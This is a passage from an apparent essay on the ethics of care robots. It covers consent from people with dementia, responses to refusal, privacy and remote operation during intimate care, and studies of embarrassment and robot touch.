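These provisions oblige a carer to consider what the person wants, but if he can't explain it, she still needs a way to find out. Jan Dewing developed a method for doing this in research. When people with dementia could not give informed consent, ethics committees and researchers often left them out of studies or asked a relative to agree for them. Dewing (2008), in *Process Consent and Research with Older Persons Living with Dementia*, objects that a relative can agree before anyone has spoken to the person. In her method, permission from relatives or staff only allows the researcher to approach the person.

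The researcher first learns how the person looks when content and how they would show reluctance, for example by writing down their facial expressions at different levels of well-being. The researcher then establishes whether the person has legal capacity and, if not, what choices they can still make. Next, the researcher makes the proposal in a form that suits the person, such as a few words, a picture or the object itself. In a study that involved filming, Dewing let people handle the camera. After the first yes, the researcher looks for consent again on every occasion and during each one, sometimes with someone who knows the person checking the interpretation. Finally, the researcher reports any concerns about the person's well-being and helps them settle back into their day.

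A carer using process consent to wash Grace in the bathroom would find out how Grace shows that she has had enough. The carer would hand Grace the warm flannel before starting, and look for her agreement again before moving from her face to her underarms. *Actively involving people with dementia in qualitative research* (McKeown, Clarke and colleagues, 2010) suggests using process consent for all clinical interventions. Alzheimer's Society's *Consent and capacity of people with dementia* includes it in guidance on involving people whose ability to consent may fluctuate.

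A little evidence suggests that people with dementia can give consistent answers. In *A processural consent methodology with people diagnosed with dementia*, eight people with various diagnoses kept saying they wanted to take part from one meeting to the next, however bad their memory problems were. But all eight could put their decisions into words, and they were agreeing to talk to a researcher, which most people would prefer to being washed by someone.

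The method also has a limit that matters more in care than in research. When people can't make even small choices, Dewing accepts that the researcher may leave them out of the study, but a carer can't leave a resident unwashed indefinitely.

### A resident who pushes the carer away

Mr Dale, another invented example, is 84, has advanced dementia and lives in a care home. He has wet himself. When the carer reaches for his waistband, he pushes her hands away and tells her to get off.

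She first has to consider whether he can make this decision. If he understands from a simple explanation that he is wet and that his skin may get sore, and would still rather watch the end of his programme, the choice is his, and she can only offer again later. If he believes he is dry and takes her for a stranger stealing his trousers, he probably lacks capacity for this decision. His push is still dissent, and she has to find the least restrictive way of getting him clean.

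The carer could leave and come back. Ten minutes in wet trousers is unlikely to harm Mr Dale, and he may have been refusing the interruption more than the wash. But a man who remembers four previous offers may agree because he is tired of them, and that yes isn't freely given. Mr Dale may not remember the offers, but they may still upset him, so the carer needs to limit how often she returns.

She can also try a different carer or method. If Mr Dale accepts help from a male colleague, he was probably objecting to her. If he calms down when she gives him the flannel, he was probably objecting to other people's hands. Either change respects his refusal because it removes something he disliked. But singing with him while a colleague slips off his trousers only makes him less likely to notice. That may well be kinder than force, and sometimes justified, but the carer should recognise that she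 is acting without his assent.

The carer could also wash only what is necessary. This means taking off the wet clothes, cleaning and drying the skin that the urine has reached, and then stopping. His hair and face can wait, because the purpose is to prevent soreness and infection, and washing the rest of him against his will would not help with that.

Staff should proceed against his resistance only as a last resort, and section 6 applies as soon as anyone holds his hands. Being damp for ten minutes would not justify force, but faeces in an open sore probably would after three attempts to clean it over an hour. Even then, the staff should hold him as briefly and lightly as they can, keep him covered, tell him what they are doing and stop once the sore is clean. If this happens every morning, the home needs a different care plan, because it is hard to claim that daily force is necessary when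 nobody has tried to find out why he resists.

### What makes permission hard for a machine

A robot in the carer's place would have to work out whether the push was a refusal, a spasm, a flinch from something cold or the reaction of a man who doesn't know where he is. Feeding robots already have a milder version of this problem. Carers told Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (*Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, 2020) that they wait for an open mouth before bringing food closer, so the researchers made their robot wait for one too. In tests of *WAFFLE* (2025), a system that estimates when someone is ready for the next bite, people opened their mouths in anticipation as the food approached, and the robot stopped.

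Calinescu and colleagues use assent as a proxy for a person's autonomy and have the robot detect it by voice recognition. This would miss a person who assents during a wash by lifting an arm. And if the robot records only whether the person assents, it can't distinguish refusal from silence.

If the robot mistakes a spasm for a refusal, it wastes a few seconds, but if it mistakes a refusal for a spasm, it uses force on someone. Suppose a designer judges the second mistake 50 times as bad as the first, and let *p* be the probability that the push is a refusal. Carrying on then has an expected harm of 50*p*, and pausing has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so the robot should pause whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. This calculation applies only when it is unclear whether the push is a refusal. If the push is clearly a refusal, saving time is not a reason to carry on.

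At such a low threshold, the robot would constantly stop for someone who has frequent spasms. It would have to learn that person's ordinary movements, much as Dewing's researcher learns a person's expressions. Confusion is easier to deal with at first, because a confused refusal is still dissent, so the robot can stop before working out whether the person is confused.

Even a clear yes may come from politeness or dependence. For *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) held 21 focus groups with 123 older people, relatives and professional carers in Britain, France and the Netherlands. The groups discussed invented cases, including that of Louis, 75, who won't let his robot tell his family when he falls. An older participant in Birmingham thought the family did so much for Louis that there was "a bit of a quid pro quo". A Dutch professional carer suggested that his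 children could tell him they would be unable to look after him unless he agreed. Both views are understandable, but hearing them would make Louis less free to refuse.

A robot might relieve some of this pressure, because nobody is offended when Louis sends it away. But if the robot is the only thing that can wash him before Thursday, he depends on it as he would on a daughter. The care provider has to make sure that someone who refuses the robot can have a human carer instead, because better wording of the question won't remove that dependence.

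Time is another difficulty. Permission for care can last for weeks, while the software that controls a robot arm may adjust its movement many times a second. The robot can't ask at that rate. It has to act on a stored yes, so its designers must decide what each yes covers and when it lapses. For Mrs Hall, a reasonable scheme might look like this:

| She agrees to | Her yes can last | It ends early if |
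|---|---|---|
| Help with dressing every morning | Until the next review of her care plan | Her health or wishes change, or the company changes the robot |
| Getting dressed now | Until she is dressed | She refuses, becomes confused or is away from the task for long |
| The robot guiding her right arm | While her arm goes along with the movement | She pulls back, stiffens, winces or says stop |

A limp arm is a problem for this scheme because it goes along with any movement, whether Mrs Hall is relaxed, asleep or unconscious. The robot should therefore look for a positive sign now and then, even one as slight as her lifting her elbow towards the sleeve. Fluctuating capacity is also a problem. A yes given at eight in the morning, when someone is clear-headed, doesn't cover undressing her at nine in the evening, when she may no longer know what the robot is.

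It would probably be better for the robot to ask again only when her answer might change: before it uncovers her, before it touches a new or intimate part of her body, and before a movement that hurt last time. At other times, it could say what it is doing and be ready to stop. If it asked before every touch, it might put 30 questions to her in one wash, and by the tenth, many people would be saying yes as automatically as they dismiss cookie notices. The robot would log 30 consents, though she had considered only a few of the questions.

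### How much control people want

In 2020, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a robot arm feed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. In the low-autonomy version, each person chose the angles at which the fork speared the fruit and reached their mouth, and told the robot when to approach. Other versions automated one of these decisions. Participants found that the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully autonomous one they had tried earlier, but they showed no clear preference for the partly automated versions. Eight more people who watched the robot on video showed no significant preference either. With so few people, this is weak evidence that autonomy makes no difference to them.

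Individuals did have firm views. One man disliked going "step by step" and wanted to give a single command, but also wanted to control the speed. Another preferred the robot to act autonomously but wanted it to ask him how to proceed if it failed. People with more severe limitations gave higher ratings on the questions about autonomy, perhaps because answering a robot takes more effort for someone who works a computer by sipping and puffing on a tube. They may also have fewer alternatives. One of them said that the robot's limitations wouldn't stop him using it, since it "totally beats going hungry". That is a good reason to use a feeding robot, but it makes it hard to tell whether his approval reflects a preference about control.

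*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people were more satisfied on average when they steered the robot themselves, even though full autonomy took significantly less effort.

People's sense of control also seems to depend on who programs or steers the robot. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people at an American university to rate, on a five-point scale, how much in control they would feel of four kinds of household robot. Compared with a robot that the user steers, the estimated rating was about 0.9 points lower for one that acts by itself after the user has taught it, about 1.9 points lower for one that acts by itself on the manufacturer's program, and 2.0 points lower for one that a professional steers remotely. The participants also wanted more control when the stakes were higher,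 as in making a snack for a child with allergies. All of them were between 18 and 34 and were imagining household tasks, so the figures may not apply to Mrs Hall. Still, companies that offer a remote operator as reassurance may find that it makes people feel less in control.

A robot might avoid asking many questions by responding to what people already do. In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) analysed comments from trials of two such feeding robots. WAFFLE uses sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing, talking and head movements, and waits while the person is busy. CRAFTT uses a camera to look for signs of discomfort in the person's face, head movements and gaze, and adjusts how fast and how close the fork comes.

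In 11 of 15 relevant comments about WAFFLE and 13 of 15 about CRAFTT, people said they felt in control because the robot responded to them. People liked not having to signal for every bite. A few preferred a version that waited for them to open their mouths, because they wanted to give an explicit cue. Missed cues made people feel less in control. Only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments. When two people with motor impairments tried WAFFLE at home, one chose the least assertive of its five settings and the other chose the most assertive.

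These comments show that people felt in control, but not that they were. One participant in the CRAFTT trial "really felt" able to stop the robot by reacting to it, but this doesn't show whether it would have stopped for a deliberate refusal. That matters much more when a robot is washing someone than when it is feeding them a snack. Gupta and colleagues suggest that designers might combine natural cues with an explicit safety override, which seems the minimum for a robot that touches someone's body.

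Evidence on other intimate tasks is thinner. *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (2021) studied robot help with putting on shoes and a jacket, including preferences for the robot's speed and how much it talked, but the participants were able-bodied. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) involved people with severe physical impairments. It aimed to learn from a few questions how often they wanted notifications from a robot and how fast and close it should move. The researchers deliberately left out feeding and handing things over. Comparable work on robots that bathe people is hard to find.

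### What should happen after a refusal

People differ so much that each of them should probably set how often the robot asks. Its response to a refusal should vary much less. For a wash, it could go like this:

1. The robot stops and lets go, unless letting go would hurt the person. Halfway through a lift, it first sets them down.
2. It says what it was doing and asks whether they want it to stop.
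3. If they say yes, or give no clear answer, it covers them, moves away and records a refusal. It doesn't count this as a failed wash that it should learn to avoid.
4. It offers again later, up to a limit in the care plan, and changes whatever the person seemed to object to.
5. If waiting could cause harm, it tells the person that it is calling a human carer, and does so.

The fifth step gets harder if the person also objects to the call. Under a rule from Calinescu and colleagues, even an emergency call after a fall can be held back if the person has not assented to it.

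If the person has capacity, nobody may override a refusal of washing or dressing. Professional carers in Jenkins and Draper's groups usually took the same view of Louis's online gambling, and some suspected that children who wanted to stop him were worried about their inheritance. Some older participants were more sympathetic to the children, who would have to deal with the consequences. Families have their own interests, but when someone lacks capacity, the legal test is that person's best interests.

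If a person lacks capacity, the decision may belong to an attorney he chose while he still had capacity, or to a deputy appointed by a court. Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* doesn't protect a carer who acts against a decision the attorney or deputy has made within their authority. The exceptions are life-sustaining treatment and acts that prevent a serious deterioration while someone seeks a court ruling. An attorney can authorise force only under the same conditions of necessity and proportion that apply to a carer. If there is no attorney or deputy, the carer usually has to judge as she did with Mr Dale, and the court can settle serious disputes.

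None of these roles suits a robot. Only an individual aged 18 or over can be an attorney for someone's personal welfare. A carer's protection depends on what she reasonably believes, and it is hard to see how a robot's probability estimate could count as a reasonable belief. If Mr Dale keeps resisting, a human should make the decision. With present machines, a human should also do any holding.

This rule could itself cause harm. At three in the morning, with one member of staff for 30 residents, Mr Dale might lie soiled for an hour when a strong enough robot could have cleaned him in five minutes. But to use force lawfully, whoever is responsible for the robot would have to rely on its judgment of his capacity, the likely harm and the right amount of force. The robot's main evidence for those judgments might be a push. The care home can shorten the wait by adding another member of staff to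 the night shift.

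## Does undressing in front of a machine invade privacy?

Some people would choose a robot even if the care home had plenty of night staff, because no human would then see them soiled or naked. Whether the robot spares them this depends on what human carers protect when they close a door or look away, and on who can see through the robot's cameras.

### What carers protect

For a long time nobody treated the handling of naked patients as formal knowledge, partly because nursing had no formal language for it. Lawler's *Behind the screens* (1991) used interviews with nurses to describe how they do it, and coined the word "somology" for the social side of body care. In her account, nurse and patient have an unspoken agreement. The patient does what the nurse asks without being too embarrassed or too free about being naked, and in return the nurse protects the patient's privacy.

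Johnson's *Notes on the Tension Between Privacy and Surveillance in Nursing* quotes Lawler's definition of privacy, which includes having no audience, exposing no more of the body than necessary, avoiding embarrassment and keeping the person's dignity. A closed door removes the audience, and a towel limits the exposure. A carer who looks away shows that she isn't taking advantage of her position, but she could look back at any moment, so the person still has an audience and is no less exposed.

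Johnson gives examples of staff neglecting this. An Australian patient said nurses took her to the bathroom on a commode chair, past visitors and cleaners, in a gown that gaped at the back. It also matters who sees. A young man on a British ward put off giving stool samples for many weeks because he would have had to hand them in a clear pot to nurses his own age.

The carer herself still sees the person undressed. Twigg's *The Body and Bathing* (2003) draws on interviews with older and disabled people in Britain who had help with washing at home, and with care workers and managers. Twigg points out that the person in the bath is naked and seated, while the helper is clothed and usually younger and stronger. Some of those being bathed saw themselves through the younger helper's eyes, which Twigg calls the gaze of youth. One of them, Mrs Kennelly, compared herself with a pretty care worker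 of 28 and called herself "the ugly lump".

Several habits made this easier to bear. Nearly everyone could wash their own genital area, at least with some indirect help, and workers managed the bath so that they rarely had to touch it. People sometimes talked as if a bath just meant having their back washed. The back is fairly neutral, people could admit to enjoying having it scrubbed, and turning it towards the worker hides the rest of the body. Gloves also help, according to *Dressing disrupted*, an article on clothing in dementia care, because they put some physical and symbolic distance between the carer and the body.

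Most people in Twigg's study also wanted a friendly worker they had got to know through the bathing itself. When an agency sent a stranger, some refused the bath and had the worker do housework instead. Relatives weren't clearly better, because people feared their family would stop seeing them as the person they had been. Most people adapted to being washed, but they didn't necessarily stop minding it. When the interviewer asked Mrs Elster, who had been confined to bed for six years, whether she had got used to being washed or just had to put up with it, she said she had pretty well learned to put up with it.

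A robot could reproduce some of this. It can close the door, and the same robot can come every morning, whereas agencies with high staff turnover can't promise the same human carer. But turning its head away does nothing to protect Mrs Hall's privacy if a camera on its arm is still running.

### A helper who is nobody

The German Ethics Council accepted that people can find it a relief not to have a human carer present during intimate hygiene. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* (Felber, Pageau and colleagues, 2021) uses this point to argue for building robots that help with washing, dressing and using the toilet.

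Felber and colleagues focus on social dignity, which rises and falls with how people treat each other. They set aside the dignity that every human being has regardless of treatment, because neither a robot nor a careless nurse can take it away. Social dignity consists of dignity-of-self, which is a person's self-respect, and dignity-in-relation, which is the respect that other people convey. Adults normally wash, dress and use the toilet alone, and Felber and colleagues think they do so to preserve dignity-of-self. Help from another person, however kind, breaks that solitude. A robot is a tool, so using one is closer to managing alone. They conclude that someone who needs help with these activities will usually prefer a robot to a human.

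Felber and colleagues deliberately exclude hair grooming, medical examinations, cooking and eating from their argument. They would leave these to human carers, because people value company in them or at least don't expect to do them alone. They also hope human carers would have more time for conversation and suffer less sexual harassment from the people they wash.

Felber and colleagues' premise about solitude is sound for most adults in Western countries, and Twigg makes the same observation. Their conclusion is less secure because it is a prediction about what people will prefer, which they haven't tested. They allow that human help may feel intrusive mainly to people who aren't used to it, so the argument probably applies better to someone newly home from hospital than to Mrs Elster. It also doesn't apply well to a man with dementia who takes the machine for a person, since he won't feel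 alone with it.

Whether a care robot counts as a tool also depends on its design. A long-handled sponge is plainly a tool, but the talking robot that Townsend and colleagues imagine is harder to ignore, and its remote support team may be watching.

Robohub's *Balance of privacy and control key to acceptance of robot bath assistants* (2014) reports a poll of the site's readers about robots that help people bathe. Almost half wanted the robot to be fully autonomous, with no human supervision, mainly because they were uncomfortable bathing in front of a human carer. Another 39% preferred to give it partial control, 13% chose full autonomy with human supervision, and 4% wanted no autonomy. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, and readers of a robotics website are unlikely to be typical of people who need help bathing.

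### Experiments on embarrassment

Few experiments have had people undress for a machine. In *The influence of robot anthropomorphism on the feelings of embarrassment* (2010), Bartneck, Bleeker and colleagues told 44 students at a Dutch technical university that they were trying out a health system. Some used a box with cables, blinking lights and loudspeakers. Others used one of two versions of the iCat, a small robot with an animated face. The still version gave short commands, while the lifelike version followed the student's face and spoke in full sentences. All three machines used the same synthetic voice.

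Each student was alone in the room with the machine, which asked them to read an eye chart, then undress and step on a scale, and finally take their rectal temperature. If a student refused to undress or use the thermometer, the machine repeated the request up to three times. According to the paper's breakdown, 18 of the 44 students stripped to their underwear, and nobody undressed further. Nine completed the temperature reading. Observers counted signs of embarrassment, and the students rated their own feelings afterwards.

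| Average per student | Technical box | Still robot | Lifelike robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand movements | 0.60 | 2.73 | 2.46 |
| Posture shifts | 0.27 | 2.73 | 3.08 |
| Nervous smiles | 1.53 | 0.67 | 2.69 |
| Self-rated embarrassment, on a seven-point scale | 2.22 | 3.16 | 2.77 |

The machine's form made a statistically significant difference to all three kinds of behaviour in the table, but not quite to the students' own ratings. The students fidgeted much less in front of the box, which suggests that even a toy-like face makes a machine seem more like an onlooker. Nervous smiles don't fit this pattern, since they were rarest in front of the still robot. The analysis covered only 37 students, 31 of them men, all aged 18 to 22. Bartneck and colleagues didn't compare the machines with a human nurse, so their experiment can't show that undressing for a machine is easier than undressing for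 a person.

In a pilot test with the door unlocked, participants were reluctant to undress because somebody might come in. For the main experiment, the researchers had the students lock the door from the inside. But three hidden cameras were running, and two experimenters were watching, one operating the machine from the next room and the other scoring the student's behaviour from live video. None of the students noticed. When they learned about the cameras afterwards, seven refused to release their recordings, which the researchers then deleted. The students' low embarrassment in front of the box was therefore no evidence that they had privacy.

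Comparisons of machines with humans come mostly from shops and services. In the first of five studies in *Robots do not judge* (Holthöwer and van Doorn, 2022), 98 students chose whether to collect a free product from a robot or a human, and had to say aloud which product it was. When the product was embarrassing, such as haemorrhoid cream or a sex toy, 75% chose the robot, compared with only 32% when it was something like hand cream.

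This is stronger evidence about saying "haemorrhoid cream" to a stranger than about care, partly because Holthöwer and van Doorn had the human assistant speak in a monotone and keep a neutral expression to match the robot. That makes the comparison fair, but it removes the friendliness that helped the people in Twigg's study. A robot that is easier to face than an expressionless student may not be easier to face than a care worker Mrs Hall has known for two years.

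In another of the studies, 407 online participants saw a photograph of either a robot or a human behind a pharmacy counter and imagined collecting antibiotics there. When the antibiotics were for a sexually transmitted disease, participants expected to feel less judged by the robot (2.77 on a seven-point scale, against 4.10 for the human) and were slightly more willing to buy from it (5.48 against 5.15). For an ear infection, they preferred the human. A further study found that people felt more judged by a highly human-like robot than by a machine-like one, which agrees with the Dutch result. A World Economic Forum article (2021) describes a similar experiment, in which 170 people imagined booking a clinic visit for haemorrhoids with a human or robot receptionist. It also concludes that robots may reduce embarrassment.

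Someone imagining themselves at a counter is dressed, expects no touch and can walk away. A person being bathed is undressed, has to be touched and can't easily leave. Holthöwer and van Doorn cite interviews in which older people preferred robots to humans for tasks such as housekeeping and medication reminders, but not for shaving or getting dressed. Those preferences may change as people get to know the machines, but for now they count against Felber and colleagues' prediction. The experiments give more support to the narrower idea of leaving the face off a robot that washes people, since it can ask permission through a plain loudspeaker.

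### Who else can see?

A human carer who sees Mrs Hall undressed remembers it vaguely. A robot may record her exactly, and other people may watch live or view the recording later. HRI Value Compass mentions users' discomfort with the idea that a remote operator could see very private moments at home. It also describes a more general unease about a machine that might be observing, which can lead people to change how they behave at home even when nobody is watching.

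Companies' plans for bringing humanoids into homes include remote operation. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid, and told buyers they could book a company employee to steer it through chores it hadn't learned. 1X said an operator could not connect without the owner's approval, and owners could blur people in the operator's view and mark parts of the home off limits.

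These protections are sensible for folding laundry but work poorly for intimate care. An operator who has to free Mrs Hall's elbow from a sleeve needs to see the elbow, so the video can't blur her. Making the bathroom off limits would leave her without remote help in the room where she is most likely to need it. The approval also has to come from Mrs Hall, even if her daughter owns the robot.

Recordings can spread further than live video. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that test versions of a robot vacuum from iRobot had captured images inside homes, including one of a woman on the toilet, and that workers hired to label such images had posted some in online groups. iRobot said the people in the test had agreed in writing to share video for training. Even if they had, they presumably hadn't agreed to have images of themselves posted in online groups.

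### One picture and three recipients

That case is hard to describe if privacy only separates secret information from public information. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a different account, called contextual integrity, which she develops most fully in *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her view, privacy requires information to flow in ways that fit the setting it comes from. Describing a flow requires five details: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Suppose a patient tells a doctor about a rash in confidence, and the doctor tells the patient's employer. The information is the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed, so the flow breaks the norms of medicine.

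Nissenbaum treats a new flow of information that breaks existing norms as suspect, but not automatically wrong. She then asks whether the new practice serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one.

Suppose a robot is dressing Mrs Hall and its camera takes one picture while her nightdress is off. The picture could go to three places.

The first is a support centre, which the robot contacts because the blouse has caught behind Mrs Hall's shoulder and it can't free it. The nearest equivalent in human care is calling a colleague into the room. Mrs Hall would see the colleague come in, could object, and would expect her to leave afterwards. Sending the picture fits that norm fairly well if Mrs Hall agrees to the call, one trained operator looks at the picture for this purpose, and nobody keeps it. The operator can still see her without being seen, which makes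 the nakedness even more one-sided than in Twigg's bathrooms. Showing the operator's name and face on the robot's screen would help a little. If the company then keeps the picture to review the quality of its service, those conditions are no longer met, and keeping it needs a separate justification.

The second recipient is Mrs Hall's daughter, who pays for the robot and wants to know that her mother is all right. Mrs Hall may be happy to let her daughter know that she was dressed by eight, or that her shoulder is getting worse. A picture of Mrs Hall half naked would add almost nothing that her daughter needs. It could also change how her daughter sees her, which is the harm that people in Twigg's study feared from relatives' help. A short message would be enough, provided that Mrs Hall agrees to that too.

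The third is a collection of pictures used to train future robots rather than to care for her. Removing her name and blurring her face makes it harder to identify her, but strangers would still be handling a picture of her body for a company's benefit. Hospitals normally ask patients separately for permission to use their photographs in teaching. A robot company could do the same, provided that refusing doesn't reduce her morning help or disadvantage her in any other way. The pictures would help other people with stiff shoulders, which could count in favour of the new flow on Nissenbaum's second test. But paid volunteers could supply many of the pictures, and Mrs Hall can't easily take hers back once it has been used to train a model.

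This method's weak point is that it depends on existing norms, and hardly any exist yet for robots in bathrooms. A company might compare its support centre to a colleague in the doorway, while a critic might compare it to a stranger at the window. Each conclusion depends largely on the comparison chosen, so that choice needs defending too.

### A knock or a question

The robot's arrival in the room can also intrude on someone's privacy, even if it records nothing. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed residents, staff, relatives and other people at a nursing home about a planned robot that would fetch residents from their rooms and take them to therapy. They asked open questions about each step, then asked people to choose the three most important values from 14 cards. They also ran two focus groups, one of which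 included a demonstration with a real robot.

Residents were generally willing to let the robot into their rooms, but on different terms. Some were satisfied if it knocked and then came in, though one of them also wanted it to explain briefly why it was there and to enter so that the resident could see who it was. Another resident said that the robot shouldn't enter without permission. This difference matters a good deal to someone who is getting dressed, because she can keep the door closed if the robot asks first, but has only a second or two to reach for a towel if it knocks and comes in.

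Only five residents took part, so the study shows that such differences exist but not how common they are. The robot was also meant to walk with people who were already dressed, and someone who accepts a knock before therapy might well insist on being asked before a wash. Asking is the safer default because a resident who finds it tedious can switch it off, whereas a robot that didn't ask by default would expose someone before she could object.

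Zhong and Schmiedel's interviews also give an everyday example of Nissenbaum's point. One participant accepted the robot knowing what people had told it, but objected to it knowing personal facts that a third party had entered. Relatives disliked the idea of giving it any family information. One resident didn't want to deal with the robot every day, which data protection would not solve. HRI Value Compass similarly reports that people may need guaranteed times without a robot around, even if they can switch it off.

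### Sensing less of the body

Designers can reduce what the robot sees, what it keeps or what it passes on. Each choice protects against something different, and most make some part of the work harder.

| Measure | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, which measures distances, in place of colour video | Hides skin, scars and most facial detail, but still shows the shape of the body | The robot can't see redness, blood or dirt, and may miss a wince |
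| Thermal camera | Hides most of what identifies a face, but still shows the body's outline | Steam, warm water and wet cloth confuse the picture |
| Touch and proximity sensors | Produce no picture | The robot knows only about what it touches or nearly touches |
| Processing on the robot, with no stored video | Keeps pictures from companies, relatives and thieves | Engineers can't review mistakes, and the robot has less computing power |
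| Voice-only calls while the person is undressed | Keeps the operator from seeing her | The operator can't see a trapped arm |
| A visible cover over the camera | Blocks the view for everyone, and she can check it herself | The robot loses that camera completely |

Touch and proximity sensors can follow a limb that cloth hides from a camera. In *Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing* (2019), Zackory Erickson and colleagues fitted a robot with electrodes that detect a nearby limb electrically, which let it follow an arm or leg through clothing and through a wet washcloth. Such a sensor would let Mrs Hall keep her towel on, so that neither the operator nor the daughter would see her body and no images of it would enter the training set. But the sensor can't detect a wince, and a robot that guides a stiff arm needs to respond to one.

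Processing pictures on the robot is the most convenient measure for designers, since the robot can still use its cameras. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study in which medical staff and caregivers considered a camera that detects falls in an older person's bathroom. The medical staff worried about dignity and wanted to respect a request to stop filming, while the caregivers saw observation as part of their duty. The researchers responded with software that works out the positions of the person's joints from the camera images instead of storing the footage. The caregivers are still warned of a fall, and there is no stored footage to leak. But this doesn't meet the request to stop filming, because the camera is still on and the person has to trust the manufacturer about what happens to the pictures.

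Several measures together would probably serve Mrs Hall better than any one alone. The robot could point one colour camera at her face, to catch a wince, and follow her arms with depth or proximity sensors. It could process everything on board and make its calls by voice, adding a picture only if she agrees to one after covering herself. When it has finished, it could slide a cover over every lens. Software could switch the cameras off just as well, but she couldn't see that it had.

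If only she can open the cover, the robot can't see her when she faints in the shower. If the robot can open it too, the cover would protect her privacy less reliably. With the cover closed, the robot could still hear that she had stopped answering and call someone to come in person.

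## What is comfort during care, and can a robot detect it?

A sensor can measure a room's temperature or the force on an arm, but no sensor can measure comfort as a whole. Mrs Hall can be warm but in pain, or free of pain but frightened. A robot can measure some parts of comfort much more easily than others.

| Part of comfort | What a human carer notices | What a robot could measure |
|---|---|---|
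| Warmth | Shivering, goose pimples, cold hands | Temperature of the air, the water and the skin |
| Pressure and pain | A wince, a red mark, a limb that goes stiff | Force at its hand, the angle of the joint, resistance to movement |
| Pace | Held breath, or an arm that tries to help and can't keep up | The speed of its own hand, and how long the person takes to respond |
| Predictability | A start at the first contact | Whether it gave notice, and any sudden movement afterwards |
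| Posture | Sliding down the bed, gripping the rail | Positions of the joints, and weight on a pressure mat |
| Manner and apparent purpose | Whether the person takes the touch as help, fuss or a liberty | Very little, apart from what the person says |

Even the easy measurements need careful interpretation. Wet skin loses heat quickly, so a room that is warm enough for a clothed carer, or matches the thermostat setting, may be too cold for the person being washed. There is a little experimental evidence on pace. In *How Do Communication Cues Change Impressions of Human-Robot Touch Interaction?*, Hirano, Shiomi and colleagues moved their robot's hand at about 5 centimetres a second because people in an earlier study had preferred that speed to 0.5 or 50. But that speed was for touching a healthy hand, and a robot pulling a sleeve over a stiff shoulder may have to move more slowly and sometimes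 wait.

In the same experiment, the 28 participants felt more comfortable when the robot kept looking at their faces during the touch than when it glanced down at their hands. The men were more comfortable touching the robot than being touched by it, while the women showed no clear difference.

### The robot that wiped 56 arms

The best-known experiment on the purpose of a robot's touch used Cody, a human-sized machine with two arms and no face. In *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*, Chen, King and colleagues (2013) had Cody wipe the forearms of 56 Georgia Tech students, each lying in a hospital bed in a mock ward. An experimenter told the students the robot would imitate nursing duties by gesturing, but did not say it would touch them.

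Cody's hand was a flat plate with a piece of towel on the underside. The robot lowered the plate until it detected contact with the forearm, wiped about 14 centimetres one way and back, and withdrew. The approach, wipe and retreat each took about seven seconds. The four versions, each with 14 students, differed only in the words and their timing.

| Purpose | Robot speaks before the touch | Robot speaks after the touch |
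|---|---|---|
| Cleaning (instrumental touch) | "I am going to rub your arm. I am going to clean you." | "I have rubbed your arm. I have cleaned you." |
| Comforting (affective touch) | "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." | The same words |

In every version the robot added that the doctor would be there shortly. Afterwards the students rated how aroused (roughly, stirred up), pleased and in control they had felt, and filled in a checklist of positive and negative feelings. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with statements about the touch. A sensor on two fingers recorded skin conductance, which rises with arousal because the skin sweats.

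As Chen and colleagues expected, students responded better to cleaning than to comforting. Ten of the 28 students in the comforting versions agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning versions. Students also rated the cleaning touch as more necessary, with an average of 4.8 against 2.9 for the comforting touch. Both differences remained significant after correction for the number of measures tested. Students enjoyed the cleaning touch more, felt less aroused by it and were more willing to repeat it, but these differences were not significant after the correction. Since the hand did the same thing each time, the difference must have come from what students thought the touch was for.

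The second prediction, that people would respond better if the robot spoke first, failed. Nine of the 11 relevant measures went the other way. Students who heard the robot first were more aroused, and this difference remained statistically significant after the correction. They also reported fewer positive feelings (25.1 against 30.0 on a scale from 10 to 50) and a stronger wish not to have been touched, though the statistical evidence for these two differences was weaker.

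The voice may simply have startled the students. The robot had been silent until then, and one student complained of its "thundering voice". Skin conductance rose by a similar amount whether the robot's first action was to speak or to move its arm. The arm took seven seconds to reach them, so students who heard nothing beforehand could still see the touch coming, which probably served as a quieter warning.

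### Why this is not evidence against asking

The result is a poor reason for a designer to leave out the question before a touch, mainly because Cody never asked one. It announced what it was about to do and then did it, whatever the student might have wanted. But when Mrs Hall's carer asks whether now is a good time, the answer can change what happens next.

Half of the warnings didn't mention touch. Students in the comforting version heard that everything would be all right, so only 14 people in the experiment heard beforehand that Cody would touch them. Chen and colleagues found no sign that the effect of timing differed between cleaning and comforting, but with groups this small, they could easily have missed a real difference.

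The students' comments also suggest the opposite. Fifteen of the 56 said they would have liked some kind of warning, including 11 of the 28 who had not received one.

No one in the experiment needed care, either. The students were 18 to 29, mostly studied engineering, and already had clean arms. They gave up no privacy beyond rolling up their sleeves. Someone about to have her nightdress taken off has more reason to want warning, and someone with poor sight may not see the robot's arm during the seven seconds it takes to approach.

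A later experiment with a different robot found the opposite. *Gaze-Height and Speech-Timing Effects on Feeling Robot-Initiated Touches* (Shiomi, Hirano and colleagues, 2020) compared speaking before a touch with speaking after it. According to *The persuasive power of robot touch* (Hoffmann and Krämer, 2021), the set-up resembled a hospital and the robot was Pepper, a humanoid 121 centimetres tall. People felt safer and more comfortable, and liked the robot more, when it announced the touch first. The two results are compatible if what matters is whether the announcement startles the person. In that case, a robot that had already knocked and said good morning would probably cause less alarm when it announced a touch, because the person would be used to its voice.

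### When a robot tries to comfort

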